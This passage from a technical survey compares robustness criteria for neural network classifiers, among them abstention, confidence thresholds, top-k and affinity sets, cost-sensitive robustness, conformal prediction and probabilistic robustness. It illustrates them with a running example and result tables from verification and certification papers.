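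| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

At the larger MNIST radius, the network abstains on about 34% of the digits even though its top label is correct. The PGD attack found real failures for at least 15 of those percentage points. For the other 19, it is unresolved whether the bound is too loose or the attack missed a failure.

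The bounds don't depend on the input, so the program can compute them once after training. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images then took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds and about 42 minutes for the two earlier methods.

The guarantee also depends on the code being correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier implementations could wrongly certify inputs in some circumstances, and that an attacker could exploit this. One cause is power iteration, the usual way to compute how much a layer can stretch its input. It repeatedly applies the layer to a trial direction and measures the stretch, so it approaches the true maximum from below. If it stops early, the abstention score is too low and the network answers when it should abstain. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier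 in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code.

### Making an existing classifier abstain

An already trained classifier can be given the option to return ⊥. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) suggest finding a region where a classifier is provably stable, meaning that no permitted attack changes its prediction. A new classifier then copies the old one inside that region and returns ⊥ everywhere else. The new classifier is globally robust because any two inputs within the attack budget of each other get the same label if neither gets ⊥.

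If the region in the running example contains the inputs that are stable at 0.1, the new classifier abstains on 20%. By the midpoint argument, stability at 0.05 would be enough for global robustness at 0.1, and the classifier would then abstain on only 10%.

Calzavara and colleagues compute stable regions for decision trees, which classify an input by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, and for groups of trees that vote. The number of regions to check grows exponentially with the number of trees, so their method finds only part of the stable region. The classifier therefore abstains unnecessarily on stable inputs that the method misses, but the method gives no false guarantees.

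Their main proposal, resilience, addresses another weakness of local robustness, that the score depends on which test inputs someone happened to collect. In the running example, the true rule is robust at 0.1 on all four inputs, 0.2, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.8. If the inputs had been 0.2, 0.41, 0.59 and 0.8, it would be robust on only 0.2 and 0.8.

A classifier is resilient at a test input x if it labels x correctly and is stable both at x and at every input in N(x), a set of neighbours that the collector might have drawn instead. If N(x) contains everything within 0.05 of x, the true rule is resilient on 50% of each test set. The inputs 0.39 and 0.61 now fail because the rule is unstable at their neighbours 0.44 and 0.56.

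When the attack and N(x) use the same distance metric, resilience is local robustness at a larger radius, here 0.15. Resilience adds more when the metrics differ, as in the paper's illustration, where the attacker has an ℓ1 budget (a limit on the sum of the absolute changes) and N(x) is an ℓ∞ neighbourhood. In both cases, resilience is stricter than robust accuracy and exempts no inputs near a true class boundary. Across the whole interval, the true rule is resilient on only 70% of inputs, although it is never wrong.

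### Low confidence in place of ⊥

Many networks already report a confidence, which is the highest probability that softmax assigns to any label. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use it to decide which inputs to exempt. For a threshold κ, they require

$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

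This definition is asymmetric because it places no condition on the confidence at x′. For example, at a threshold of 80%, a network fails if it classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence but classifies it as a cat with 60% confidence after a few pixels are changed.

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) consider the asymmetric version too strict if the user would reject an answer with 60% confidence anyway. Their symmetric version adds the condition conf(x′) > κ, so it forbids only a change from one confident answer to a different confident answer. A network that meets the asymmetric version at some threshold also meets the symmetric version at that threshold and all higher thresholds, but the converse fails.

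The two versions correspond to the two radii used for abstention. If a network in the running example reports x as the probability of label 1, its confidence is the larger of x and 1 − x. At a budget of 0.1, the smallest threshold that works for the symmetric version is 0.55, which exempts the 10% of inputs between 0.45 and 0.55. The asymmetric version needs a threshold of 0.6, which exempts 20%. Replacing every answer whose confidence is at or below the threshold with ⊥ turns the symmetric version into Leino and colleagues' definition.

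#### Checking two runs of a network

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "relational" for requirements that compare several runs of a network, and treats verifying global robustness over a whole box of inputs as a separate problem.

Athavale and colleagues (2024) join two copies of a network into one network. They use Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks, to search for a pair of inputs that violates the property. If Marabou proves that no such pair exists, the property holds.

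Marabou handles only functions made of straight pieces, so they replace softmax with an approximation. For n labels, the error in the confidence is at most

$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2} + 2\delta,$$

where δ is the error in approximating a single curve, 0.005 in their implementation. The total is 0.01 for two labels, about 0.34 for five and 0.51 for ten. To prove the property at a confidence of 0.9 with five labels, the approximate network has to pass at about 0.56, so many sound networks will fail the check.

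The researchers tested networks with up to 50 neurons on four tables of personal data. The network for German credit risk had violations at thresholds below 0.7 and passed above 0.75. Networks predicting income, bar exam results and reoffending passed at thresholds above 0.5, and each of these proofs took 50 seconds or less.

A pass at a threshold just above 0.5 is suspicious when there are only two labels, as with the income and bar exam networks. Confidence can't fall below 0.5 in that case, so almost no input is exempt. The network can pass only if its confidence stays very close to 0.5 everywhere within ε of its boundary, or if it gives every input in the tested region the same label.

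The same definition can test fairness by requiring confident predictions to stay the same when a sensitive attribute changes. For the network predicting reoffending, Marabou found two cases that differed in ethnicity and got different predictions, one of them with more than 99% confidence. The network passed only at a confidence threshold of 99.9%, and proving this took almost three hours.

### The smallest confidence that guarantees a stable label

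Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the threshold instead of asking the user to choose it. They measure confidence by the margin, the top score minus the next highest, and look for the smallest δ such that no permitted perturbation changes the label of any input with a margin of at least δ. In the running example with scores x and 1 − x, this value is 0.2, ignoring the tie at 0.5.

Their program, VHAGaR, searches for the highest-confidence input whose label a perturbation can still change. It encodes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables represent whether each neuron is on or off. The solver narrows the gap between a lower and an upper bound on δ, so stopping it early still gives a valid range.

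VHAGaR speeds this up in two ways. First, it computes how corresponding neurons in the two copies must relate. For example, if the perturbation blackens part of a picture, no pixel can get brighter, which limits the neurons that depend on those pixels. Second, it attacks thousands of inputs at once to find confident inputs with unstable labels, which gives the solver a good lower bound to start from.

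The networks had 20 to 2,077 neurons, and the solver had a three-hour limit. The table gives some of the results for MNIST, averaged over pairs of original and target labels. Each margin is a percentage of the largest margin that any input can reach.

| Neurons | Perturbation | Margin needed | Largest margin in the dataset | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, adversarially trained | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 3.9 |
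| 100, adversarially trained | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 0.4 |
| 550 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 |
| 550 | Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 30% | 0.8 |
| 550 | Rotation by 10° | 80–81% | 30% | 1.6 |
| 2,077 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 |
| 2,077 | Shift by one to three pixels each way | 99% | 42% | 3.5 |

When the required margin exceeds every margin in the dataset, the guarantee holds but typically covers no real digit. This happens for the small network at a budget of 0.1, which is low for MNIST, and for the slight rotation and shift.

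These high thresholds don't show that the networks fail on real digits. VHAGaR considers every possible image, so a single image of meaningless noise can raise the threshold for all the others if the network classifies it confidently but a perturbation can change its class.

Across the experiments, VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds differed by 1.9 percentage points on average. Marabou, which the researchers adapted to the same task, had an average gap of 154.7 points and took about 130 times as long.

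### Following two inputs through the network together

The 2026 paper replaces the exact search with an approximation that scales better. Athavale and colleagues describe a set of inputs by a centre and several directions, along each of which one may move by any amount between −1 and 1. Such a set is called a zonotope. For two inputs x and y between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, their construction gives

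$$x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,$$

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term moves both inputs together, while b and c let them drift apart by at most 0.1. Between them, these formulas produce every permitted pair and no others.

Their tool, TwoSafe, then carries both inputs through the network layer by layer and separately tracks the difference between the two runs, which gives a tighter bound than subtracting one run's range from the other's. The only approximations come from neurons using the ReLU function, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. If such a neuron's input could have either sign, TwoSafe adds another direction to cover the possible error.

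At the output, TwoSafe checks for each pair of different labels whether the first run could produce one and the second run the other, with enough confidence to count as a violation. If this is impossible for every pair, the property holds. If the answer is unclear, TwoSafe cuts one of the directions in half and checks both parts.

The table shows the times for some of the proofs. The time limit was two hours.

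| Network | ReLU neurons | Inputs | ε | Threshold | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 7 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Particle types at CERN | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timed out | 58 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 112 min | 106 min |
| Human activity from sensors | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s |
| Human activity from sensors | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timed out | 11 s |

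The 2024 method succeeded only on the smallest of these networks. On the others it timed out, ran out of memory or reported violations that were not real.

The perturbations are still small. The sensor readings range from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.01 is 1/200 of the range, about a sixth of the usual relative budget for CIFAR-10. At that budget, TwoSafe also found that the activity network violates the symmetric version at a threshold of 0.6, so the network can switch between two activities while being more than 60% confident in each.

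### Guarantees that cover nothing

Leino and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier abstaining on every input satisfies the definition with ⊥. Their certified accuracy metric counts only correct answers, so such a classifier scores zero.

The confidence criteria have no such safeguard, and like score stability, they depend on the scale of the scores. With two labels, dividing scores of 5 and 2 by 100 lowers the confidence from 95% to 51%. If no input reaches the threshold after such a change, the network satisfies the criterion without becoming more robust. VHAGaR's percentages avoid this problem because they are relative to the network's largest margin.

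Athavale and colleagues raised the same concern in 2026 and checked whether TwoSafe found any input above the threshold. It did for every network except the one for collision avoidance, so the proofs for that network may apply to an empty set. But finding one confident input gives little information about how many there are. Reporting the share of test inputs that are both above the threshold and correctly classified, which is the confidence version of certified accuracy, would be more informative.

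### Forcing an abstention

An attacker who can't get a wrong label may still be able to make the classifier abstain. The table shows what an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can do to the true rule in the running example. The middle columns count inputs that already get ⊥ without an attack, and the last column compares answers with the label of the original input.

| Abstention radius | ⊥ without an attack | ⊥ possible under attack | Different label possible under attack |
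|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% | 0% |

With a radius of 0.05, an attacker can move 0.46, where the classifier abstains, to 0.56, where it answers 1. The definition allows this because one of the two inputs gets ⊥ and the answer for 0.56 is correct. A radius of 0.1 removes these cases, but the attacker can then block an answer on 40% of inputs.

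A wide enough gap between the classes prevents abstentions on natural inputs, but an attacker can still force them. If no natural inputs fall between 0.39 and 0.61, for example, a classifier with a radius of 0.1 abstains only under attack, such as when an attacker moves an input from 0.39 to 0.45. An abstention then at least indicates an attack.

The harm an attacker can do by forcing abstentions depends on how the system handles rejected inputs. If people review them, the attacker can only waste the reviewers' time, although too many rejected inputs could overwhelm the reviewers. A car that abstains on a road sign still has to act, and the robustness guarantee doesn't cover whether that action is safe.

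### Confident errors

Abstention makes small errors in the boundary much less harmful. When errors are judged by the true label of the perturbed input, a classifier that switches at 0.501 instead of 0.5 has an error of 20.1% under attack. An abstention radius of 0.05 removes this error, because the classifier then gives no answer between 0.451 and 0.551. The same is true for any switching point between 0.45 and 0.55, since the abstention band covers every mislabelled input. An attacker can still force the classifier to abstain.

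These criteria still allow larger errors. If the true label changes at 0.5, a classifier that switches at 0.6 and abstains from 0.55 to 0.65 wrongly answers 0 from 0.5 to 0.55. It still satisfies the global property, which doesn't refer to the true label. An attacker who moves an input from 0.45 to 0.54 changes its true label, but the classifier still answers 0. This is an invariance-based adversarial example. The relabelled digits of Tramèr and colleagues pose the same problem, since a network that keeps its old answer with high confidence violates none of these criteria.

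A narrow error with high confidence is easier to catch. Suppose a network has memorised the wrong label 1 at 0.23 and is confident both there and at the correctly labelled inputs around it. The network then fails both confidence criteria, and a version of it that abstains within 0.1 of any boundary gives no answer near 0.23.

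## Allowing some labels to be exchanged but not others

Some label changes do little harm, even when an attacker causes them. If a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle and the classifier can return only one label, either answer is acceptable. Mistaking a leopard for a jaguar is an error, but an understandable one. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) argues from such cases that a classifier need not separate every pair of labels by a margin. Its criteria allow some label changes near an input and forbid others.

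### Sets of leading labels

Let F<sup>k</sup>(x) be the set of the k labels with the highest scores at x. Top-k robustness requires this set to stay the same throughout the neighbourhood:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F^k(x) = F^k(x') \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

Top-k robustness is not weaker than local robustness, even though top-5 accuracy is easier to achieve than ordinary accuracy. Suppose the scores are 5.0 for "dog", 2.0 for "wolf" and 1.8 for "fox", and the difference between any two scores can change by at most 1.0 within the perturbation budget. No label can overtake "dog", so the classifier is locally robust. But "fox" can overtake "wolf", which changes the top two labels, so the classifier is not top-2 robust.

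Relaxed top-K robustness solves this by accepting any set size up to a limit K. It requires that

$$\text{for some } k \le K: \quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F^k(x) = F^k(x') \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

With K = 1, this criterion is the same as local robustness, and raising K only adds ways to satisfy it. K must be smaller than the number of labels, because the set of all labels never changes. The running example has two labels, so any classifier would satisfy the criterion with K = 2.

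Leino and Fredrikson's printed definition is weaker than the formula above because it lets k depend on the perturbed input x′. Suppose K = 2 and the ranking at x is dog, wolf, truck. At one neighbour the ranking is dog, truck, wolf, which has the same top label. At another it is wolf, dog, truck, which has the same top two. If these are the only other rankings nearby, x satisfies the printed definition, since k = 1 works for the first neighbour and k = 2 for the second. But {dog} fails at the second neighbour and {dog, wolf} fails at the first, so the classifier has no stable set to report. A user needs the version with one k for the whole neighbourhood, which Leino and Fredrikson use in both their explanation and their proof.

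Affinity robustness also restricts which labels may share a set. The user lists groups of labels, called affinity sets, and the stable set F<sup>k</sup>(x) must fit inside one of them. If {dog, wolf} is a group and {dog, truck} is not, an attacker may be able to exchange "dog" and "wolf" but not "dog" and "truck". If every group contains a single label, affinity robustness is the same as local robustness.

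### Certifying a set

To certify a set of k labels, Leino and Fredrikson compute the smallest margin between a label inside the set and a label outside it, after allowing for the largest possible change:

$$m^k(x) = \min_{j \in F^k(x)} \Big[ f_j(x) - \max_{i \notin F^k(x)} \big(f_i(x) + \varepsilon K_{ji}\big) \Big].$$

Here K<sub>ji</sub> is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the scores of labels j and i. If the margin is positive, no label outside the set can overtake any label in it.

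A classifier might give scores of 5.0 to "dog", 4.8 to "wolf" and 1.0 to "truck", again with differences that can change by at most 1.0. For "dog" alone, the margin is 5.0 − (4.8 + 1.0) = −0.8, so the proof fails. For {dog, wolf}, the weaker member is "wolf", and the margin is 4.8 − (1.0 + 1.0) = 2.8. This guarantees that "truck" will stay in third place, although "dog" isn't guaranteed to stay ahead of "wolf". The classifier abstains, using the same construction as Leino and colleagues, only if every permitted set fails.

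A non-constant classifier can meet this criterion everywhere without abstaining. Suppose a classifier on the unit interval returns "low" below 0.25, "middle" from 0.25 to 0.75 and "high" above 0.75, and its second choice is always the nearest other label. With a budget of 0.1, the neighbourhood of 0.2 crosses a boundary, but the top two labels are "low" and "middle" throughout. Around 0.5 the second choice changes, but the top label is always "middle". No neighbourhood contains both a change in the top label and a change in the set of top two labels, so every input meets the criterion at K = 2.

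The small-steps proof doesn't apply because the reported set can change gradually, from {low, middle} to {middle} to {middle, high}. If two inputs within the budget of each other both have certified sets, one set contains the other, so an attacker moving between them can add labels to the reported set or remove them, but not do both.

### Results on images

Leino and Fredrikson tested the criteria on three datasets at an ℓ2 budget of 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten land-use classes, CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. "Correct" in the table means that the certified set contains the true label. The last column is the remainder, the share of images whose certified set omits the true label.

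| Data | Criterion | Certified, correct | Rejected | Certified, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Local robustness | 74.9% | 20.4% | 4.7% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river | 79.8% | 17.0% | 3.2% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river, crops | 81.9% | 15.1% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local robustness | 28.1% | 64.0% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 7.8% |
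| CIFAR-100 | Affinity: 20 superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% | 7.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Local robustness | 22.4% | 63.9% | 13.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 27.6% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because a network allowed to output five labels has an easier task than one that must output one. A network that ranks the labels identically for every image would score 1% on CIFAR-100 under local robustness and 5% under relaxed top-5. The scoring is also generous, because it uses the largest certified set even when a smaller one would pass. On Tiny-ImageNet, the relaxed criterion let the network answer on 19% more of the images, but most of the additional sets were wrong.

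Some of the improvement holds even under the stricter single-label criterion, though. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network guaranteed a single label for 5% of the images that the standard network had rejected. Training for the relaxed criterion apparently helped it meet the stricter one on those images.

The sets often make sense. The standard EuroSAT network rejected 39% of the highway images, and the relaxed network certified 72% of those. It typically paired "highway" with "annual crop" where a road crossed a field and with "residential buildings" where it passed a neighbourhood. Many river images got a set that included "highway", because a 64 × 64 pixel patch may not show enough detail to tell a river from a road.

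CIFAR-100 comes with 20 superclasses of five related classes each. The relaxed network wasn't trained on these superclasses, yet 78% of its certified sets fit inside a single one. Sets with only one label always fit, which may account for part of that figure. Rejecting the sets that didn't fit would have raised the rejection rate from 56% to about 66%, but a network trained with the superclasses as affinity sets rejected only 60%.

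### Who chooses the groups

The affinity sets for EuroSAT let "highway" and "river" be exchanged with each other and with any one other class. This is reasonable if the aim is to allow for confusing pictures, but it is a poor choice for mapping roads, because an attacker could add highways to the map or remove them without violating the criterion.

Leino and Fredrikson also tested a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which gives one of five instructions: hard left, left, clear of conflict, right or hard right. Each pair of adjacent instructions forms an affinity set. At a budget of 0.01, their network certified 74.9% of inputs correctly and rejected 19.5%, and it could check a whole batch in milliseconds. An earlier method based on formal verification took 7.6 hours on average for each input it certified. The dataset consists of random inputs labelled by an existing network,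 so "correct" means only that the two networks agree.

This grouping is also questionable. "Left" and "clear of conflict" are adjacent, so a classifier can meet the criterion even if an attacker can change an instruction to turn into an instruction to fly straight on. How serious that mistake is depends on where the other aircraft is.

Affinity sets also apply to every input alike. Exchanging "dog" and "wolf" is easy to excuse in a blurry picture, where people would disagree about the label. But a classifier can also meet the criterion when a tiny perturbation changes its label for a clear picture of a dog to "wolf", provided that the other labels score far enough below these two.

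### Keeping the correct label on the list

*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) certifies that a given label stays among the top k, regardless of how the rest of the list changes. Its method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and ranks the labels by how often they appear. A small perturbation can change these frequencies only by a limited amount.

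Let p<sub>l</sub> be the probability of label l under noise of standard deviation σ. Take the k most probable rivals, and let P<sub>t</sub> be the total probability of the t weakest among them. The certified radius R is the solution of

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_l) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big) = \min_{1 \le t \le k} \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(P_t) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The left side is the lowest probability to which an attacker can reduce label l. To push l off the list, all k rivals have to overtake it, and the right side limits how far the weaker ones can rise together.

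Suppose the probabilities are 50% for "dog", 40% for "wolf" and 10% for "truck", with σ = 0.5. "Dog" is certain to stay first only within a radius of 0.06, because "wolf" is close behind. "Dog" is certain to stay in the top two within a radius of 0.32, because "truck" would also have to overtake it.

At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, Jia and colleagues certified that the correct label ranks first for 46.6% of ImageNet test images, in the top three for 57.8% and in the top five for 62.8%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 45.2% for ranking first, 58.8% for the top two and 67.2% for the top three. The certificates rely on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allow a 0.1% chance of error.

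Leino and Fredrikson object that this evaluation uses the true label, which nobody knows for a new input. Requiring every label on the list to stay there would avoid the problem, but that is top-k robustness, which has the flaw described earlier. The objection matters for a classifier in use, but less for comparing classifiers on labelled test data, since ordinary robust accuracy uses the true label too. The program can also report a separate radius for each label on the list without knowing which one is correct.

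### Putting a price on each mistake

Affinity sets treat an exchange of labels the same way in both directions, but one direction may do much more harm than the other. For example, accepting a malicious program as harmless is usually worse than blocking a harmless one. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, therefore use a cost matrix, in which C<sub>ij</sub> is the harm done when an attacker gets the classifier to label an input of true class i as class j. The cost is zero if the change doesn't matter.

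If all the costs are 0 or 1, the cost-sensitive robust error is the share of relevant inputs for which the method can't rule out every harmful change. For other costs, the method adds up the costs of the changes it can't rule out and averages them over the inputs. Training penalises these changes in proportion to their cost, alongside ordinary classification errors.

The table compares this training with training for robustness against all changes, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

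| Data | Harmful change | Error, general training | Error, cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST | 8 to any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST | Any even digit to any other digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frog to bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any animal to any vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |

Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed for MNIST and improved for CIFAR-10. The benefit tends to be smaller when more changes count as harmful, because the network can ignore fewer changes.

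Weighting some errors more heavily than others can also favour a wrong boundary. In the running example, suppose the only harmful error is answering 1 when the true label is 0. An attack can cause this error in the true rule for inputs from 0.4 to 0.5, which are 20% of those with label 0. A classifier that switches at 0.6 makes no harmful errors under attack, but it mislabels a tenth of all inputs. This may be a sensible precaution if the weights are right, though the criterion still scores each answer against the original label, as robust accuracy does.

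*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to larger networks. Its certified radius depends only on the most probable harmful label, so it is never smaller than the ordinary radius. In the example with 50% for "dog", 40% for "wolf" and 10% for "truck", the certified radius is 0.32 if only "truck" is harmful.

They also applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, weighting the error of calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, their training achieved certified cost-sensitive robustness of 34.4%, compared with 21.7% for the best alternative. Even without an attack, the classifier detected only 41.3% of malignant lesions, which was the highest rate among the robust training methods they compared but far too low for a doctor to rely on.

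Zhang and Evans acknowledge that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no obvious costs tied to a real security problem, so they designed the costs in these experiments for illustration. In one set, which imitates a cheque forger, the cost of mistaking one digit for another is the square of their difference. In a real application, someone who bears the consequences would have to set the costs, and a certificate computed with the wrong costs could fail to reveal the most damaging attack.

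### Sets that contain the true label

A stable set of labels can be wrong, as the Tiny-ImageNet results show. Conformal prediction instead chooses a set large enough to contain the true label with a stated probability. It scores how poorly the correct label fits each input in a labelled sample, then sets a threshold that only a fraction α of the scores exceed. For a new input, it returns every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

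An attacker can break this guarantee by making the correct label appear to fit badly. Robust versions therefore include every label that could meet the threshold somewhere within the budget. For an original input X with true label Y, and any perturbed version X̃ within the budget, they guarantee

$$P\big(Y \in C(\tilde X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where C is the reported set. This is an average over inputs, so the sets may fail much more often for one kind of picture than for another. In the running example, a robust set built from the true rule contains both labels between 0.4 and 0.6. With only two labels, this tells the user no more than an abstention would.

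The sets can also be very large. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use a Lipschitz constant to bound the effect of a perturbation. On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget of only 0.02 and a 90% coverage target, their sets contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average. A competing noise-based method returned all 1,000, which guarantees that the right label is included but doesn't narrow down the answer. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, report smaller sets for noise-based methods, using about 150 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image instead of roughly 10,000. Attacks can also target set size directly, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents one that makes ordinary conformal sets as large as possible.

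### Acting on a set

A set is useful when its labels call for the same action. A driver should brake for a dog or a wolf, so {dog, wolf} is as good as a single label to a driver, but a shepherd needs to know which it is. This suggests grouping labels by how the user would respond to them rather than by visual similarity, although the same classifier would then need different groups for different users.

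Another option is to replace a set of related labels with one broader label. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does this for networks that label each part of a picture. If the network's labels for noisy copies of the picture vary between "rider" and "person", the method certifies "human" instead of abstaining. The broader label contains less information, so counting it as fully correct would overstate the method's performance, but a car that has to stop for either doesn't need the distinction.

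## Requiring agreement on most perturbations or most inputs

Local robustness fails if a single perturbation in the neighbourhood changes the label, and strict global invariance fails if a single pair of nearby inputs gets different labels. Two weaker criteria, both of which researchers call "probabilistic", tolerate a few exceptions. Probabilistic robustness requires most random perturbations of one input to keep its label. Probably approximately global robustness requires most of the confidently classified inputs in a random sample to be locally robust.

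### The share of perturbations that change the label

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measure how likely a random perturbation is to change the prediction:

$$I(x) = P_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big(F(x') \ne F(x)\big).$$

The tester chooses the distribution p, for example uniform noise within the budget. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that the probability under p gives more information than a yes-or-no check, because it also measures how often adversarial examples occur. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) makes the same comparison, noting that the worst-case criterion depends only on whether the probability of a consistent label is below one.

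To get a pass-or-fail criterion, one sets a tolerance ρ and requires

$$P_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big(F(x') = F(x)\big) \ge 1 - \rho.$$

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose training for robustness to most perturbations because they consider training against the worst one too conservative. Probabilistic robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which it gives the same label under most perturbations.

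In the running example, let the noise be uniform within the budget of 0.1. A fraction (0.1 − d)/0.2 of the perturbations then moves an input at distance d from 0.5 across the boundary. With ρ = 0.1, the true rule passes if d is at least 0.08, so it fails for inputs between 0.42 and 0.58. The share of failing inputs falls from 20% to 16%.

No classifier can do better. Take two inputs on opposite sides of 0.5 that are less than 0.16 apart. Their neighbourhoods are each 0.2 wide, so they overlap by more than 0.04. Any label in the overlap is wrong for one of the two inputs. An input passes only if the wrong label covers at most a tenth of its neighbourhood, or 0.02, so at least one of the two fails. Pairing inputs in this way shows that at least 16% of inputs fail.

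The relaxation therefore reduces the penalty for legitimate label changes but does not remove it. At the input 0.48, 40% of the perturbations change the true label, and the true rule still fails there because its predictions change with the label. The criterion also does not distinguish the true rule from rules with nearby thresholds, since every threshold between 0.42 and 0.58 has a probabilistic robust accuracy of 84%.

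Averaging over inputs does distinguish them. If we perturb every input at random and check the prediction against the original label, the true rule is wrong 5% of the time, the rate found earlier by blurring, while a threshold of 0.55 is wrong 6.25% of the time. Webb and colleagues' probability can be averaged over inputs in this way. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists the result as a separate measure, total statistical robustness.

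Scher and Trügler (2022) argue in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is a poor guide to these probabilities. Suppose a network has memorised a mistake and returns 1 for inputs between 0.229 and 0.231. The inputs 0.18 and 0.45 are both about 0.05 from a change of label, so an attacker can fool the network at either one. But only 1% of the perturbations of 0.18 land in that interval, while 25% of the perturbations of 0.45 cross the true boundary.

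### What happens in high dimensions

This difference between random and adversarial perturbations becomes very large for photographs. Suppose perturbations are limited to an ℓ2 ball of radius R around an input in n dimensions, and a flat decision boundary lies 0.05R from the input. An attacker can cross the boundary by moving just over 0.05R straight towards it, but a random perturbation crosses it only if its component in that direction exceeds 0.05R.

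To find out how often that happens, start with the squared distance of a uniformly random point from the centre of the ball. Its average is R² × n/(n + 2). All n directions are alike, so each contributes an equal share, and movement along any one of them has a variance of

$$\frac{R^2}{n+2}.$$

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the standard deviation of movement along one direction is R/√3074, or about 0.018R. The boundary is 0.05/0.018 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations away. With so many dimensions, this movement is almost exactly normally distributed, and the chance of exceeding 2.8 standard deviations on one side is about 0.3%.

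| Distance to the boundary | Crossing in 1 dimension | Crossing in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the radius | 49.5% | 29% |
| 5% of the radius | 47.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% of the radius | 45% | About 1 in 70 million |

The same tolerance therefore lets the decision boundary be much closer to the input in higher dimensions. With ρ = 0.1, a flat boundary must be at least 80% of the radius away in one dimension, but only 2.3% in 3,072 dimensions. A network can therefore pass this test on a photograph even though an attacker can change its answer with a perturbation only a fortieth of the radius.

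Measurements on real networks, whose boundaries are not flat, show a similar gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested a ResNet-18 that is 87.72% accurate on CIFAR-10. On the images it had classified correctly, it kept the right label in 97% of trials under uniform ℓ∞ noise of up to 16/255, but on none of the images under AutoAttack at the same budget.

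### Estimating small probabilities

The simplest way to estimate the probability of a label change is to draw many perturbations and count how many change the label. If none of N draws does, the probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 draws, and ruling out one in a hundred million takes about 300 million.

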